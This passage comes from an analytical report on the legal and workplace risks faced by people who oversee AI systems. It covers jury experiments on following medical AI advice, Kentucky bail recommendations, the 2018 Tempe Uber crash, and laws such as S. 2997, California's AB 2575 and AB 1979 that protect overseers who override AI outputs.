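When the AI recommended the standard dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.77 and those who rejected it scored 3.87, a large difference (Cohen's d = 1.14, or slightly more than one standard deviation). When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors who accepted it scored 5.09 and those who rejected it scored 4.55, a small difference (d = 0.31). In both cases, participants judged doctors more harshly for rejecting good advice than for following bad advice.

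*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with new participants in 2023 and 2024. It included German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table gives the average ratings from both studies.

| Dose given | AI's advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, later study | German adults | German doctors |
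|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | Unusual | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Unusual | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Unusual | Standard | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

A doctor who rejects an AI's advice to give the standard dose also departs from normal practice, so the large difference in the 2020 study combines the effects of both choices. Comparing doctors who gave the same dose separates these effects. In 2020, agreement with the AI added 1.22 points whichever dose the doctor gave, and giving the standard dose added 0.68 points whether or not the AI agreed. Participants therefore gave more weight to the AI's opinion than to normal medical practice.

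In the later US sample, the AI's agreement added only 0.42 points and the standard dose 0.29. People may have become less impressed by AI, or the samples may have differed in other ways. Among the German doctors, the AI's agreement added 0.24 points for the standard dose and 0.76 for the unusual one, but with only 248 doctors, the difference could be due to chance.

In all three later samples, rejecting unusual advice was about as acceptable as following it. Doctors face the greatest legal risk when they depart from both the AI's advice and standard care. Hart was in a similar position, since the alert and the hospital's protocol both pointed towards giving fluids.

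Michael Bernstein and colleagues studied missed diagnoses instead. As Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) explains, they asked more than 1,300 people to judge lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. They randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the problem, and whether participants learned the AI's error rates. In the brain-bleed case, the share who sided with the patient was:

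- just over 56% when the radiologist had no AI
- 50% when the AI also missed the bleed
- nearly 75% when the AI found the bleed and the radiologist did not

A correct AI hurt the radiologist's defence by almost 19 percentage points, while an AI that made the same mistake as the radiologist helped it by only about 6.

Under the threshold rule, a radiologist's fear of lawsuits should have different effects on flagged and unflagged scans. If the AI flags a bleed and the radiologist wrongly dismisses it, the patient may sue, and most jurors will probably side with the patient. If the radiologist accepts a false flag, the patient usually just has an unnecessary test. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore lead radiologists to accept false alarms. If the AI calls the scan clear, reporting a bleed risks only an unnecessary test, while agreeing may mean missing a real bleed, so the same fear may also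 encourage radiologists to look for bleeds that the AI missed. Grayson Baird, one of Bernstein's co-authors, worries about the cost and anxiety for patients who get needless follow-up.

The risk to radiologists also depends on what jurors know. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the share of participants siding with the patient fell from half to a third if they were told how often the AI's "all clear" results were wrong. Keeping a record of its AI system's error rates could therefore help a hospital's doctors as well as its patients.

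How the radiologist works also affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment by the same team, in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had dismissed a correct AI flag. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it before seeing the AI's result. Recording an independent judgement first, recommended in the section on expertise as a way to keep skills fresh, may therefore also protect the overseer. The experiment did not test whether reading the scan twice also catches more bleeds.

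All these participants judged short written cases, whereas real jurors hear competing experts and deliberate. Most malpractice cases also settle before reaching a jury. But lawyers negotiate with the likely verdict in mind, and a doctor may be cautious about overriding the AI long before anyone sues.

### Bail judges and the cover of a recommendation

Bail decisions are a real-world example of what can happen when following a recommendation becomes safer for the person deciding. Judges have a personal reason to be strict. They may get the blame if someone they release without bail money commits a crime, but they face less scrutiny for keeping someone in jail, because nobody can find out how that person would have behaved if released.

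*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied a change in Kentucky that may have weakened this reason. The state's algorithm gave each defendant 0 to 24 points for the risk that they would miss court or be arrested again. Before June 2011, officials could tell the judge whether the risk was low, moderate or high, but the algorithm came with no recommendation. A new law then recommended release without bail money for everyone at low or moderate risk (fewer than 14 points) and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

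Albright compared about 131,000 cases from before and after the change. Judges had previously released 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants without requiring bail money. The new policy raised this share by 15 percentage points, or about half, but there was no similar rise among high-risk defendants. Part of the increase may have come from another legal change that required judges to consider the risk level. Albright estimated that they had already done so in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, she found that the recommendation itself made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off.

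The rate of lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors. Judges would have learned almost nothing new about these defendants from the risk level, so the recommendation itself seems to have changed their decisions.

Albright suggests that the recommendation protected judges by letting them share the blame for a bad release with the legislature. Suppose the judge suffers a loss of 1 from demanding money from someone who would have behaved, and a loss of 9 from releasing someone who goes on to offend. Under the threshold rule, the judge demands money once the risk exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. If the recommendation lowers the loss from a bad release to 4, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, and defendants with a risk between 10% and 20% go free without paying. In this case, lowering the judge's personal risk reduces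 overrides, which is good or bad depending on whether the recommended leniency is right.

The figures fit this explanation but do not prove it, because Albright could not observe what judges feared. Judges may have followed the recommendation because it came from the legislature, or because demanding money now required them to give a reason.

An algorithm's recommendation may not shield judges from public blame. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked 2,765 Americans about a judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation, after which the driver killed a pedestrian. Compared with a judge who had decided alone, participants blamed the judge about 9% more when an algorithm had recommended probation, and about 6% more when it had recommended prison and the judge had rejected the advice. People did blame the algorithm for bad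 advice, but this did not reduce the blame they put on the judge. The increases were small and did not reappear in a second experiment, so the algorithm probably made little difference to how much people blamed the judge.

Advice can shift some responsibility to the adviser, but AI advice seems to shift slightly less than human advice. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people held a human adviser a little more responsible than an AI adviser when a decision-maker had followed the advice. The difference was only 2 to 3 points, while individual answers had a standard deviation of about 25 points.

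Kentucky's judges could still have been influenced by blame they expected, even if they would not have received it. They may also care more about what a newspaper or an election opponent says than about what the average survey participant thinks. According to Albright, after a man released on low bail killed someone, the Milwaukee district attorney whose office had let him out faced calls for removal, partly because the bail did not match the man's risk assessment. Reading about one such case may keep an overseer cautious, whatever the surveys find.

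### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people hold someone responsible for what an automated system did, although that person had only limited control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system's reputation.

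Her main examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for some of the water levels, and misleading readings led the operators to think there was too much water. They shut off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but managers had known for weeks about a clogged pipe that helped set off the accident, and designers had built a control room that hid what the operators needed to see.

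Elish agrees that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the focus on them drew attention away from people who had shaped their choices. The idea therefore covers operators who are partly at fault, provided that they get a larger share of the blame than their share of control justifies and that others with as much or more control escape blame.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) says this may happen because the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies the idea to a nurse who must check a medical chatbot and gets the blame for missing a dangerous recommendation. The operator can also suffer psychologically. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses military teams that use AI, calls this moral injury, since the operator carries the blame for a harm they could not have caused without the machine.

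The mismatch between blame and influence can be extreme when the system is much better than the operator. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) models a control-room operator with an alarm so reliable that, given how bad each kind of mistake would be, a rational operator should always obey it. The operator then has no influence over the outcome, so their causal responsibility in the model is zero, but others may still blame them when the alarm is wrong.

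Experiments suggest that people blame machines as well as humans. In three studies reported in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), participants gave automated drivers substantial blame, often as much as human drivers in similar roles, although a court cannot make a machine pay damages.

In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), Nguyen, Xu and colleagues asked 199 Americans to divide fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the company deploying the system, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told participants that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again. In 27% to 73% of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted, some of that blame moved to the user or the victim. The wide range makes the size of the effect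 uncertain, and the users in these scenarios were not professional overseers. Even so, there is no guarantee that jurors would shift all of the AI's share of the fault to the company.

### The safety driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat to take over if the system failed. The vehicle had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash, but it did not classify her consistently or detect that she was moving into its path.

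Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charge. Fortune (March 2019) reported that a county attorney had found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, which had already settled with Herzberg's family.

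The case for holding Vasquez responsible is fairly strong. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents in the United States, concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the main cause of the collision. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, notes that she had a steering wheel and a brake, and that street lights lit the dry road. The prosecutor told the judge that she had "one job and one job only". The authorities said she was watching a television show on her phone. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. On either account, she was looking away from the road.

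Under the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, she had causal power and knew that she had to watch the road. Her self-control is harder to judge. Employers should expect some daydreaming in a car that drives itself, but looking at a phone is easier to avoid, so the monotony excuses her only in part. If her lawyers were right about the messaging program, Uber also bears some responsibility for giving its drivers a second thing to look at.

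Uber had more control than Vasquez over how much the car's safety depended on her. It had switched off the car's automatic emergency braking to avoid erratic behaviour and relied on the driver to step in. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each car from two to one, according to Fortune (November 2019), while its rival Cruise still used two. The testing unit had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Uber later told investigators that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

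The NTSB listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's inadequate oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk.

The Tempe case therefore fits Elish's idea only in part, because Vasquez was not powerless to prevent the death. But of those who contributed to it, she alone received a criminal sentence, although her employer had removed both the automatic backup and the second employee who might have noticed that she was not watching. This is partly because it is easier to prove that one driver looked away than that a company's many decisions amount to a crime. Uber received no criminal sentence, but it paid a settlement, pulled its cars out of Arizona and changed its software.

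The prosecution shows that an overseer who fails to intervene can face serious personal consequences. Under the threshold rule, that risk should make overseers quicker to override. But the rule applies only once someone has noticed a possible error, and Vasquez told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere". The threat of prosecution might persuade other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it cannot keep them alert through hours in which nothing happens. A second employee or a working automatic brake would probably have done more to protect Herzberg.

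### Whether employers punish overrides

Discipline at work is probably the most immediate concern for nurses, but the evidence about it is weak. In October 2025 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to protect health workers who override AI. His office claims in *Senator Markey Introduces Legislation Requiring Human Oversight of Health Care Decisions* (2025) that health workers often have no way to overrule an AI system, or risk punishment if they do. The president of National Nurses United, a union that supports the bill, accuses health care companies of replacing nurses' clinical judgement with AI to raise profits.

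These statements come from people campaigning for a law. The campaigners don't identify any worker who lost a job or received a warning for an override, or say how often this happens. The union represents many nurses who use these systems, so its concern deserves attention, but it has an interest in limiting technology that might replace its members. The announcement includes no response from an employer.

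Hart's story is more specific, but it shows a senior colleague pressing a nurse to follow a protocol, which is much less serious than a sanction. His hospital would not comment. A hospital could reasonably argue that sepsis kills quickly and that a protocol protects patients only if nurses usually follow it. That would justify asking a nurse to explain an override, but not punishing one who had examined the patient and had a good clinical reason.

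There is better evidence that health workers are afraid. In interviews for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, doctors worried about their legal position if they disagreed with an AI recommendation. One asked, "how do we defend that in court if something goes wrong?" Another expected a psychiatrist to be blamed for trusting a machine if the patient then died by suicide. Some doctors therefore feel exposed whichever way they decide. Albright also cites a school therapist who was reluctant to let a student go after software rated the student high risk. Interviews like these show what people worry about, but not how common the worry is or how often it changes a decision.

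Counting punishments would also not show whether overseers risk discipline for overriding a system, because overseers who fear discipline may rarely override it, leaving their employer few overrides to punish. A hospital with no recorded sanctions may have managers who tolerate overrides or nurses who are afraid to make them. To find out which, the hospital would have to compare how often nurses privately disagree with the system with how often they override it, and then check what happened to those who overrode it, including those who turned out to be wrong.

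## Legal rights and protections for overseers

Fear of punishment can keep overseers quiet even if their employer has never punished anyone, so some legislators have tried to make it safer for overseers to override an AI system. Their laws and bills use five kinds of protection, each of which reduces a different personal risk.

| Protection | Effect | Cost it lowers | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
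| Right to override | Employer must let the overseer depart from the output | Arguing or asking permission | Discipline afterwards |
| Ban on retaliation | Employer may not punish the overseer for the decision | Discipline and dismissal | Lawsuits and prosecution |
| Limits on override records | Employer may not pass around a named person's overrides | Discipline and loss of reputation | Lawsuits, if courts can still obtain the records |
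| Limits on shifting liability | A company cannot escape liability by blaming the overseer | Blame for someone else's mistake | Liability for the overseer's own mistakes |
| Immunity | Nobody can prosecute (or, in some versions, sue) the overseer | Prosecution or lawsuits | Discipline at work |

None of these reduces the distress that content moderators suffer.

A right to override is worth little if the employer can dismiss overseers for using it. The law's effect also depends on whether it protects overseers who override, those who approve, or both. Under the threshold rule, overseers step in sooner when they have less to fear from a needless override, and wait longer when they have less to fear from a wrong approval. A law that excuses them for letting errors through may make them less watchful, even if it is fair to them.

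### Platform staff in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, gives one group of overseers explicit job protection. It covers companies such as ride-hailing and food-delivery platforms, which use software to assign jobs, set pay and penalise workers. It applies wherever the company is based, as long as people do the work in the EU.

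Article 10 requires these platforms to employ enough people to oversee the decisions that their automated systems take or support. Like the AI Act, it requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but it expressly includes the power to override automated decisions in that authority. Unlike the AI Act, the directive also has a clause protecting overseers from dismissal "or its equivalent", discipline and other adverse treatment for exercising their functions.

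The rest of the article gives overseers something to do with their authority:

- At least every two years, the platform must evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers, including their working conditions and equal treatment, and must involve workers' representatives.
- If the platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed workers' rights, it must take steps to prevent a repeat. These can include changing the system or abandoning it.
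- The platform must send the results to workers' representatives, and to workers and authorities who ask for them.
- Only a human being may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or take an equally harmful decision.

If a delivery app's software flags a courier for fraud because of a GPS error and a reviewer keeps his account open, the platform is not allowed to fire the reviewer for that decision. The protection applies to the job of overseeing, so it should cover reviewers who approve an output in good faith as well as those who reject one. It bars dismissal "or its equivalent", which suggests that it also covers reviewers who work as contractors.

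The directive is less clear about whether it protects overseers who make bad decisions. A reviewer who reinstates every courier without opening a file is hardly exercising an oversight function, but one who reads the files carefully and is often wrong probably is, even though a platform might reasonably want to replace them. It is also uncertain whether the person who decides to close an account counts as an overseer. A platform could assign those decisions to a separate department and argue that the job protection does not cover its staff.

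Article 10 also does not help overseers prove why they lost their jobs. If couriers and drivers who have used their rights under the directive show facts that suggest retaliation, the platform has to prove that it had another reason. Overseers would need a national law that extends the same rule to them.

Directives work through national laws, which governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass. Days after the deadline, it was still unclear how many had done so. People can't normally enforce a directive against a private employer, so in a country that is late, a reviewer dismissed by a delivery app would have to rely on existing employment law or seek compensation from the state. Courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

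### The Right to Override Act

Senator Markey's *Right to Override Act* (S. 2997, 2025), a U.S. Senate bill for health workers, contains the fullest set of protections. It defines an override as "making a decision contrary to" the output of a clinical decision support system, which is software that gives health workers predictions or recommendations about patients. The bill's definition of these systems is broad enough to include simple tools based on clinical guidelines. The bill would protect nurses, doctors who only have admitting privileges at a hospital, and insurance company staff who decide whether a health plan will pay for treatment.

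An employer that uses such a system would have to adopt a policy that lets these professionals override it in a timely manner when, in their judgement, an override is appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. It would have to tell staff that the system is in use and that they may override it. It would also have to train them in:

- how to use the system
- when an override is appropriate
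- how to carry one out
- how the developer built the system, and from what data
- the system's limitations, including possible bias

These subjects cover knowledge of the system and of interventions quite well. The bill leaves knowledge of the field to professional licensing and does not require anyone to test what staff have learned.

Each employer would also need a committee with at least as many ordinary staff as managers, including members from any union. The committee would advise on policy but would have no power to switch a system off. It would meet at least once a quarter and report its findings, which the employer would have to review.

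Under the bill, the policy must ban the sharing of "override data", meaning records of who followed or overrode the system's outputs, if the data concern a particular professional or a group whose members could be identified. The employer could still tell patients about decisions in their care and review how well the AI system performs. The bill does not specify who is barred from receiving the data. If the ban prevents a hospital's quality team from passing a nurse's record to her manager, it removes an easy way to single out people who often override the system, but it may also prevent the manager from finding out that a nurse needs help.

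The ban does not apply to legal proceedings that involve malpractice, negligence or any other violation of law. A patient's lawyer could still obtain the record of an override, so the ban lowers the risk of discipline more than the risk of a lawsuit.

Under the bill, an employer may not take an "adverse employment action" against a professional because of an override that complies with these rules. Such actions include dismissal, suspension, demotion, a retaliatory investigation, a heavier schedule, a refused promotion, lost training opportunities, the loss of admitting privileges and a bad performance review. The term also covers any other action or inaction that leaves the professional materially worse off. A separate clause protects people who complain, give evidence or discuss a possible violation with a colleague.

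Under the bill, the Department of Labor could impose penalties of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations. Professionals could also sue, and a court could award up to three times their actual losses, order their temporary reinstatement while the case continues, and add damages of $5,000 to $20,000 for each punished override. The bill sets higher damages, $10,000 to $100,000, for retaliation against a whistleblower, including one who complains about an override.

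Triple damages could partly make up for the difficulty of winning. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse over an override, she loses $60,000 before finding another job, and she has a 30% chance of proving her case. Her expected loss is:

With ordinary damages: $60,000 − 0.30 × $60,000 = $42,000

With triple damages: $60,000 − 0.30 × $180,000 = $6,000

(This leaves out legal fees, which the court could make the hospital pay, and any harm to her reputation with other hospitals.)

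The bill reduces the personal risk of overriding an output but doesn't protect a nurse who follows a wrong one, so under the threshold rule it should make nurses more willing to override. It doesn't protect against malpractice or negligence claims over an override, so a doctor who worries mainly about jury verdicts would gain little from it.

S. 2997 has not become law. Markey introduced it on 9 October 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions the same day. If Congress does not pass the bill before its current term ends on 3 January 2027, a member would have to introduce it again.

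### How AB 2575 passed and failed

California came closer with AB 2575. Assembly Member Liz Ortega introduced the bill in February 2026 after hearing health workers' concerns about AI, according to Capitol Weekly. The California Nurses Association and the California Labor Federation sponsored it. Governor Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on health workers' rights and information technology, *Assembly Bill No. 858* (LegiScan, 2022).

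*AB 2575 (Ortega)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) shows that the bill originally barred employers from using technology to replace or limit a worker's professional judgement. It also required hospitals to give staff a long description of each AI tool 90 days before using it. Ortega dropped the ban in April. In June she told a Senate committee that she would drop the 90-day notice, according to the CalMatters hearing transcript. By the end of August, the bill no longer required hospitals to describe the tools.

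The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 15 in May. LegiScan's *CA AB2575* records an 18–10 Senate vote on 28 August, with 12 senators absent. The bill fell three votes short of the 21 it needed, but the senators agreed unanimously to reconsider it. They passed it on 31 August, and the Assembly accepted the Senate's changes the same day by 51 votes to 16. Newsom vetoed it on 30 September. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, and 51 votes in the 80-member Assembly would not be enough.

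One of the two parts of the final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), covered employment. It barred employers from retaliating against a worker providing direct patient care "based solely on" the worker overriding or relying on an output. A worker could complain to the state's Labor Commissioner, who could investigate, order temporary relief and issue a citation.

The word "solely" in AB 2575 would have made these cases hard to win. Suppose a hospital dismisses a nurse who overrode an alert and had also been late twice. Under AB 2575, the hospital could defend itself by showing that lateness was part of the reason. S. 2997 uses the burden of proof from the federal aviation whistleblower law, at least for complaints to the Department of Labor. The nurse would only have to show that the override contributed to her dismissal, and the hospital would then need clear and convincing evidence that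 it would have dismissed her for lateness alone.

The liability part of AB 2575 was about who pays when a patient is hurt. California law already prevents a company from arguing in its defence that its AI system caused the harm autonomously. But a company can still try to argue that a nurse's failure to catch the error was a "superseding cause", a later event so important that it cancels the company's liability. The bill would have taken this defence away from anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed the system. They could still have shown that they took reasonable precautions, or asked the jury to assign part of the fault to the nurse.

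Suppose an AI tool misses a dangerous drug interaction, a nurse gives the drugs, and a jury awards the patient $1 million, finding the developer 60% at fault and the hospital, through its nurse, 40%. The developer would owe $600,000 unless it could use the defence, which might persuade the court that it owes nothing. Ruling out the defence would have directly addressed Elish's moral crumple zone, though the nurse would still carry her own share of the blame.

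A contract can undo this if it requires the hospital to indemnify the developer, meaning to cover the developer's losses. The hospital could then end up paying the $600,000. AB 2575 did not mention such clauses. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) describes the American Medical Association's October 2026 framework, which divides responsibility among doctors, developers and health systems and targets developers' indemnification clauses. *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) reports that the association wants liability to fall on whoever is best placed to understand and prevent a risk. At a Newsweek conference in New York, Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, said that health care providers are still the liable party in most states. He also described a "standoff" between hospitals and AI companies over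 who will be responsible for systems that act on their own.

According to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), Newsom objected in his veto message that the ban on retaliation would make the Labor Commissioner decide questions about clinical standards that are beyond that office's expertise. He did not discuss the liability clause in the message, so his reasons for rejecting it, if any, are unknown.

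The objection is only partly fair to the final text of the bill. The Labor Commissioner would have had to decide why the employer had acted. The bill expressly did not require the Commissioner to decide whether the worker had met the standard of care, and the Commissioner's finding would not have settled any malpractice case or licensing dispute. In practice, though, the two questions are hard to separate. If a hospital claims that it disciplined a nurse for dangerous care, knowing whether the care was dangerous helps the Commissioner judge whether the claim is an excuse.

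The Commissioner could judge the employer's motive without settling the clinical question, by looking at when the discipline came, whether the hospital followed its usual procedure and how it treated nurses who made similar mistakes without contradicting the AI system. If the clinical question still matters, the state nursing board could give an opinion on it and leave the motive to the Commissioner. An amendment like this would answer Newsom's stated objection while keeping the liability clause.

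### What AB 1979 protects

On the same day, Newsom signed AB 1979, which the California Nurses Association also sponsored. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom approved seven of the nine AI bills on the unions' list, and that both bills he vetoed would have protected health care workers.

Under the final text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that licensed staff can exercise independent professional judgement when a clinical decision support system informs a patient's care. They may not use AI on its own to perform a task that the law reserves for licensed professionals, or use it to direct unlicensed staff in performing one. The law should take effect in January 2027, since most California laws take effect in the January after the governor signs them.

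AB 1979 gives a nurse a good argument against a written rule that alerts are final. But it doesn't ban retaliation, give staff a right to sue, restrict who sees their override records or change liability. The Medical Board of California and its osteopathic counterpart can act against doctors who break the rules, and licensing boards can seek an injunction if a violation amounts to practising without a licence. A nurse fired for an override can't use either route to get her job back.

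"Reasonable steps" is also weaker than the wording of an earlier draft, which required hospitals to "ensure" independent judgement. The California Hospital Association objected that this would make hospitals answerable for something only the clinician controls. That objection was reasonable for a nurse's own thinking, but less convincing for staffing, protocols and discipline, which hospitals control. The California Hospital Association's *AB 1979 (Bonta, D-Alameda)* (2026) lists the association as neutral on the amended bill.

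### Immunity, protected posts and whistleblowers

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of "user-in-charge", someone who sits in a self-driving car and could take control but is not driving. The Act gives this person immunity from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. If the car speeds or runs a red light, the regulator deals with the company responsible for the car. The immunity ends if the car asks the user to take over and they do not do so within the time allowed. Users also remain responsible for matters such as insurance, and insurance law covers compensation. The government planned to bring the full scheme into operation in the second half of 2027.

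Immunity could make people careless by excusing them when they fail to step in. The Act deals with this by limiting immunity to authorised cars, which must be able to drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring them. The user-in-charge has no duty to watch the road, so nobody loses a safeguard when they stop watching. In Tempe, the car depended on its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, and immunity would have removed one of her reasons to watch the road. The British approach therefore suits systems that are safe without an overseer, and it would be a mistake to copy it for nurses or radiologists whose checks a hospital relies on.

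Data protection officers have legal protections closer to those overseers need. The GDPR requires many organisations to appoint one to advise on the law and monitor compliance. The organisation may not tell officers how to do this work, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. It must give them the resources they need, and they report directly to the highest level of management. German law goes further. If an employer had to appoint an officer, it may dismiss that officer only for a serious reason, such as gross misconduct. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice accepted such rules, provided that they still let an organisation remove an officer who lacks the necessary qualities or fails to do the job properly.

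The protection for data protection officers covers the post as well as individual decisions, so an officer has rights before any dispute begins. A hospital could protect its AI safety officer in the same way. The model fits ward nurses less well, because a hospital can't leave hundreds of nurses free of all instructions. Data protection officers also only advise and monitor, so their job security comes with no power to override anything. AB 1979 supports a nurse's judgement but doesn't give her job security.

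California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that develop the most powerful AI models. The companies may not punish these employees for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the authorities, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The largest companies must also run an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

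SB 53 protects people who report a danger but does not protect them for stopping the system. A safety engineer who warns her manager that a model is dangerous is covered if she has good grounds for believing it. If she then halts the model's training without permission, the company could punish her for halting it, although it might struggle to prove that her warning played no part. Similarly, the EU's whistleblower rules cover people who report breaches of the AI Act, so they might help an overseer who reports that her employer gave her no authority, but they were not written for someone who only refuses to follow a system's output.

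### Accountability, cost and proof

Hospitals, insurers and the state's main doctors' association opposed AB 2575, arguing that it would leave workers unaccountable. In a June letter, the California Hospital Association's *AB 2575 (Ortega)* (2026), they warned that the bill would give care workers "unfettered authority" and stop a hospital from taking corrective action even after an override had harmed a patient. They also feared that it would undermine doctors' judgement, presumably because a nurse could depart from a procedure that doctors had approved.

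This overstates what the bill would have done. Since April it had preserved each worker's duty to meet the standard of care and stay within their scope of practice, and the final text added a duty to follow the employer's written policies. A hospital could have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment, whatever the AI system had recommended, but not merely for disagreeing with the system. The final text excluded any policy that required workers to defer to the system's output, because a hospital could otherwise have cancelled the protection by writing one.

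The objection has more force against S. 2997, which protects any override that the professional judges appropriate for the patient. If a nurse sincerely but repeatedly dismissed correct sepsis alerts, the hospital would risk a penalty by recording this in her performance review. Patients could still sue, but only after being harmed. A better law would protect every override that a reasonable professional could have made, even if it turned out to be wrong, and let employers respond to the rest, starting with retraining. Legislators would then need someone to decide what is reasonable, which again raises Newsom's worry about who is competent to do so.

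The hospitals' letter also emphasizes cost. It predicts months of delay for useful tools and cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save American health care $200 billion to $360 billion a year. Most of this objection concerned the duties to describe tools and give notice, which legislators removed before the final vote. The estimate does not measure the bill's cost, and the letter gives no figure for the ban on retaliation. Hospitals would have had to defend against some complaints and keep better records of why they discipline people, but a careful employer already does much of that.

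S. 2997 would cost more, and the cost would be hardest on small employers. It has no exemption by size, so a practice with one doctor, one nurse and one diagnostic tool would apparently need a written policy, a training course and a committee that meets every quarter. Exempting practices with fewer than, say, 50 staff from the committee requirement would remove much of this burden and leave the ban on retaliation intact.

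Supporters of these protections should worry more about proof. Few managers write down that they are punishing an override. They can cut someone's shifts, give a lukewarm review or find an old mistake in the file. The worker needs to show that colleagues who agreed with the system were treated better, and the employer holds the records of how they were treated. If the nurse's chance of winning in the earlier example falls from 30% to 10%, even triple damages leave her with an expected loss of $42,000, the same as ordinary damages with a 30% chance.

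The burden of proof matters about as much as the size of the penalties. SB 53 and S. 2997 both shift it to the employer once the worker has shown that the protected act contributed to the punishment. S. 2997 also lets courts reinstate the worker during the case, which limits her losses before it is decided, and its exception for legal proceedings should give her access to the override data she needs. AB 2575 would have let the Labor Commissioner investigate and order temporary relief, but the worker would still have had to show that she was punished "solely" for the protected act.

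### The nurse and the sepsis alert under each law

The table uses the example of a nurse in Adam Hart's position who refuses to give the fluids and whose hospital then disciplines her. It assumes that she works where each law applies, although Hart worked in Nevada and the Californian laws would not have applied to him. Where a law doesn't cover nurses, the table shows what an equivalent rule for hospitals would do.

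| Law or bill | Covers the nurse? | If the hospital disciplines her | If the patient comes to harm and the family sues |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2997 | Yes, if Congress passes it | She can complain or sue, and may win triple damages | No protection; lawyers can obtain her override record |
| AB 2575 | It would have, but Newsom vetoed it | She could have complained, if the override was the only reason | No protection for the override |
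| AB 1979 | Yes | No remedy, though she can argue that the hospital failed to protect her judgement | No protection |
| Platform Work Directive | No | An equivalent would ban the discipline if she was exercising an oversight function | No protection |
| Automated Vehicles Act | No | No protection | An equivalent would prevent a prosecution but not the lawsuit |
| GDPR rules for data protection officers | No | An equivalent would ban the discipline and the charge nurse's instruction | No protection |
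| SB 53 | No | An equivalent would protect her for reporting the danger, not for refusing the fluids | No protection |

Even the two bills written for nurses might not protect her, because she refused to give the fluids but may not have disagreed with the alert. Under S. 2997, her refusal counts as an override if the software itself recommended fluids. If the software only issued the alert, and a printed protocol called for fluids after any sepsis alert, the hospital could argue that she disobeyed the protocol and did not override the software.

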